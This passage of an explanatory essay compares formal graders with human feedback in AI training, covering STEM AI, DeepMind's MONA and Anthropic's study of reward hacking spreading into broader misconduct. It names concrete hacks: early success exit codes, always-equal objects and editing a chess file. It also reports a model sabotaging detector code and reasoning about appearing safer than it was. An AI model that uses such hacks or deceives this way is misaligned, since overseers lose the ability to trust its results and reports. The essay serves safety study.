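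An answer to a SAT problem is much easier to check than to find. Much of the safety of formal tasks comes from this difference, and it has little to do with whether the grader is a program. A program certifying that a picture is original would have to search for earlier work the picture might have been copied from, just as a person would.

Christiano suggests letting the evaluator see how the agent produced its answer. If the agent looked at a particular painting, the evaluator could compare the answer with that painting. If the agent memorised the painting in its weights, it could be trained to point out similarities to existing work. But the agent would then have conflicting aims, because honest explanations sometimes lower its score.

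He also considers learning from an expert's behaviour. An expert who stacks blocks quickly might knock the tower over one time in a hundred. A clumsier agent that copies the expert's speed will always knock it over, though it could have succeeded by going slowly. An agent could instead try to infer the expert's goal from watching, but if the expert always builds a tall, stable tower, the agent can't learn whether height or stability matters more when it has to choose.

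*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the opposite approach, called *STEM AI*. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internal workings to confirm that it considers nothing else. A system without a detailed model of human behaviour would be much worse at tricking people, but its work on protein folding or new materials could still be very valuable.

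Hubinger doubts that this is enough by itself. In the limit, the best solver of scientific problems would probably still benefit from aims that conflict with people's, such as gaining resources. A system that considers only its own problems might also design another system that considers more. And a system that knows nothing about people would be little help to a developer trying to make later AI systems safe. It could even make matters worse by speeding up technology without improving anyone's ability to control it.

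Today's reasoning models are not examples of STEM AI, although they train on many of the same problems. Even DeepSeek's R1-Zero started from a model trained on vast amounts of human writing, so it had already lost any protection that comes from ignorance of people when its training on formal rewards began.

A third approach keeps human judgement but stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later.

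In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Suppose the code passes 60% of the time when the tests are thorough and every time when they are trivial. In ordinary training, thorough tests then earn an average reward of 0.6 and trivial ones earn 1.0, which favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the first step gets no credit for the later pass. If the overseer gives the thorough tests 0.8 and the trivial ones 0.2, training favours the thorough tests.

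The researchers also used a loan task, in which information could pass secretly from one step to the next, and a grid world with a camera that the agent could block. In all three tasks, ordinary training led to reward hacking over several steps, and MONA avoided it without the researchers having to detect the hacks. However, an agent trained with MONA can't discover a good long-term plan if the overseer doesn't see the value of its steps. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step, such as a flattering answer.

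### When reward hacking spreads

One argument against relying on formal tasks is that models can exploit the environments developers use in practice. Coding agents run commands on real computers, and the tests that grade them miss some errors. Language models with similar access have won at chess by editing the file that held the position. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when training rewards such shortcuts.

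The researchers took a pretrained model and gave it information about reward hacks, mostly by training it further on documents that described them. They then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew the model could exploit. In one hack, the program exits with a code that means "success" before the tests can fail. In another, the program returns an object that compares as equal to anything, so its output always matches the expected output.

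The model learned the hacks, as the researchers had expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests of other kinds of misconduct that it had not been trained on. When they asked it to work on code for a project to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, and its detectors were on average only 65% as effective as normal ones. When they asked simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included private reasoning about appearing safer than it was.

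Ordinary training on human feedback repaired only part of the damage. The model behaved well in conversations that resembled that training but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on a computer. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the hacks, for instance by penalising them.

One remedy was to change the prompt to say that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. The model still exploited them in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Anthropic calls this *inoculation prompting* and said it had begun using it in training its own models.

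The rewards and the hacks were essentially the same with and without the permissive prompt, so the exact grader can't explain the difference in what the model learned. The researchers propose that cheating appears alongside other bad conduct in the text a model first learns from, so rewarding something the model represents as cheating also strengthens the other bad conduct. If the instructions allow the shortcut, the model no longer represents it as cheating, and rewarding it strengthens other bad conduct less.

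The researchers told the model about the hacks and chose tasks that allowed them, so the study's rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. But the training tasks were real, and nobody rewarded the model for sabotage or deception. The study shows that training with a purely mechanical grader can produce a model that misleads people, if the grader has a flaw and the model has learned enough about people to see exploiting it as dishonest.

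Models can also focus on the grader outside training. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Formal tasks also leave gaps that a better grader would not fill. Solving a million SAT problems teaches a model nothing about when to keep a secret or how to break bad news. If the model is then used as an assistant, it has to learn these things from its training text or from people's feedback. DeepSeek's final R1 model, for instance, was not trained on formal tasks alone.

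### The grader and the agent's reach

Arguments about formal tasks and human feedback often compare an agent that submits answers to a logic checker with an assistant that talks to millions of people. These differ both in what grades the agent and in how much of the world it can affect. It helps to vary them separately:

| | The agent can only submit an answer | The agent can also run commands |
|---|---|---|
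| Exact checker | It can exploit a wrong formula or an incomplete set of tests | It can also edit the tests, the stored results or other files |
| Human reviewer | It can flatter, mislead or leave out bad news | It can also hide errors and alter the records that the reviewer sees |

Moving down the table from a checker to a person means a model can earn reward by persuading the grader. It also adds information about what people want, which the checker can't supply. The kind of grader does matter here, and the argument for using a checker is strong when a task has an exact and complete check, though few tasks outside mathematics and logic do.

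A system that can run commands, rather than only give answers, can also tamper with its reward, whether a person or a program does the grading. It can do more damage too. A false claim in an answer harms only people who rely on it, while a command can delete files or reach another company's computers, as misconfigured tests have shown. Cohen's argument applies mostly to systems that can run commands, because it requires an agent that understands how its reward is produced and can interfere with that process. The argument works equally well whether the reward comes from a perfect measuring device or a fallible person.

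An exact checker therefore offers little reassurance about an agent with broad access to computers. A coding agent that trains on tests it can edit may be more dangerous than a chatbot that trains on a fixed reward model and can only write text. But a chatbot can be the more dangerous of the two if it trains on users' ratings, remembers their conversations, and has some users who depend on it, because its words may then do serious harm even if it never runs a command.

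Developers can prevent some kinds of cheating by limiting what the agent can access. They can run the tests in a fresh container that the agent has never touched, store the results where it can't write, and cut its connection to the internet. They can't isolate a human reviewer in the same way, because the reviewer has to examine the answer to judge it, and the answer can influence that judgment. More time, better tools and a second opinion make the reviewer harder to mislead, but the risk remains as long as a person is the grader.
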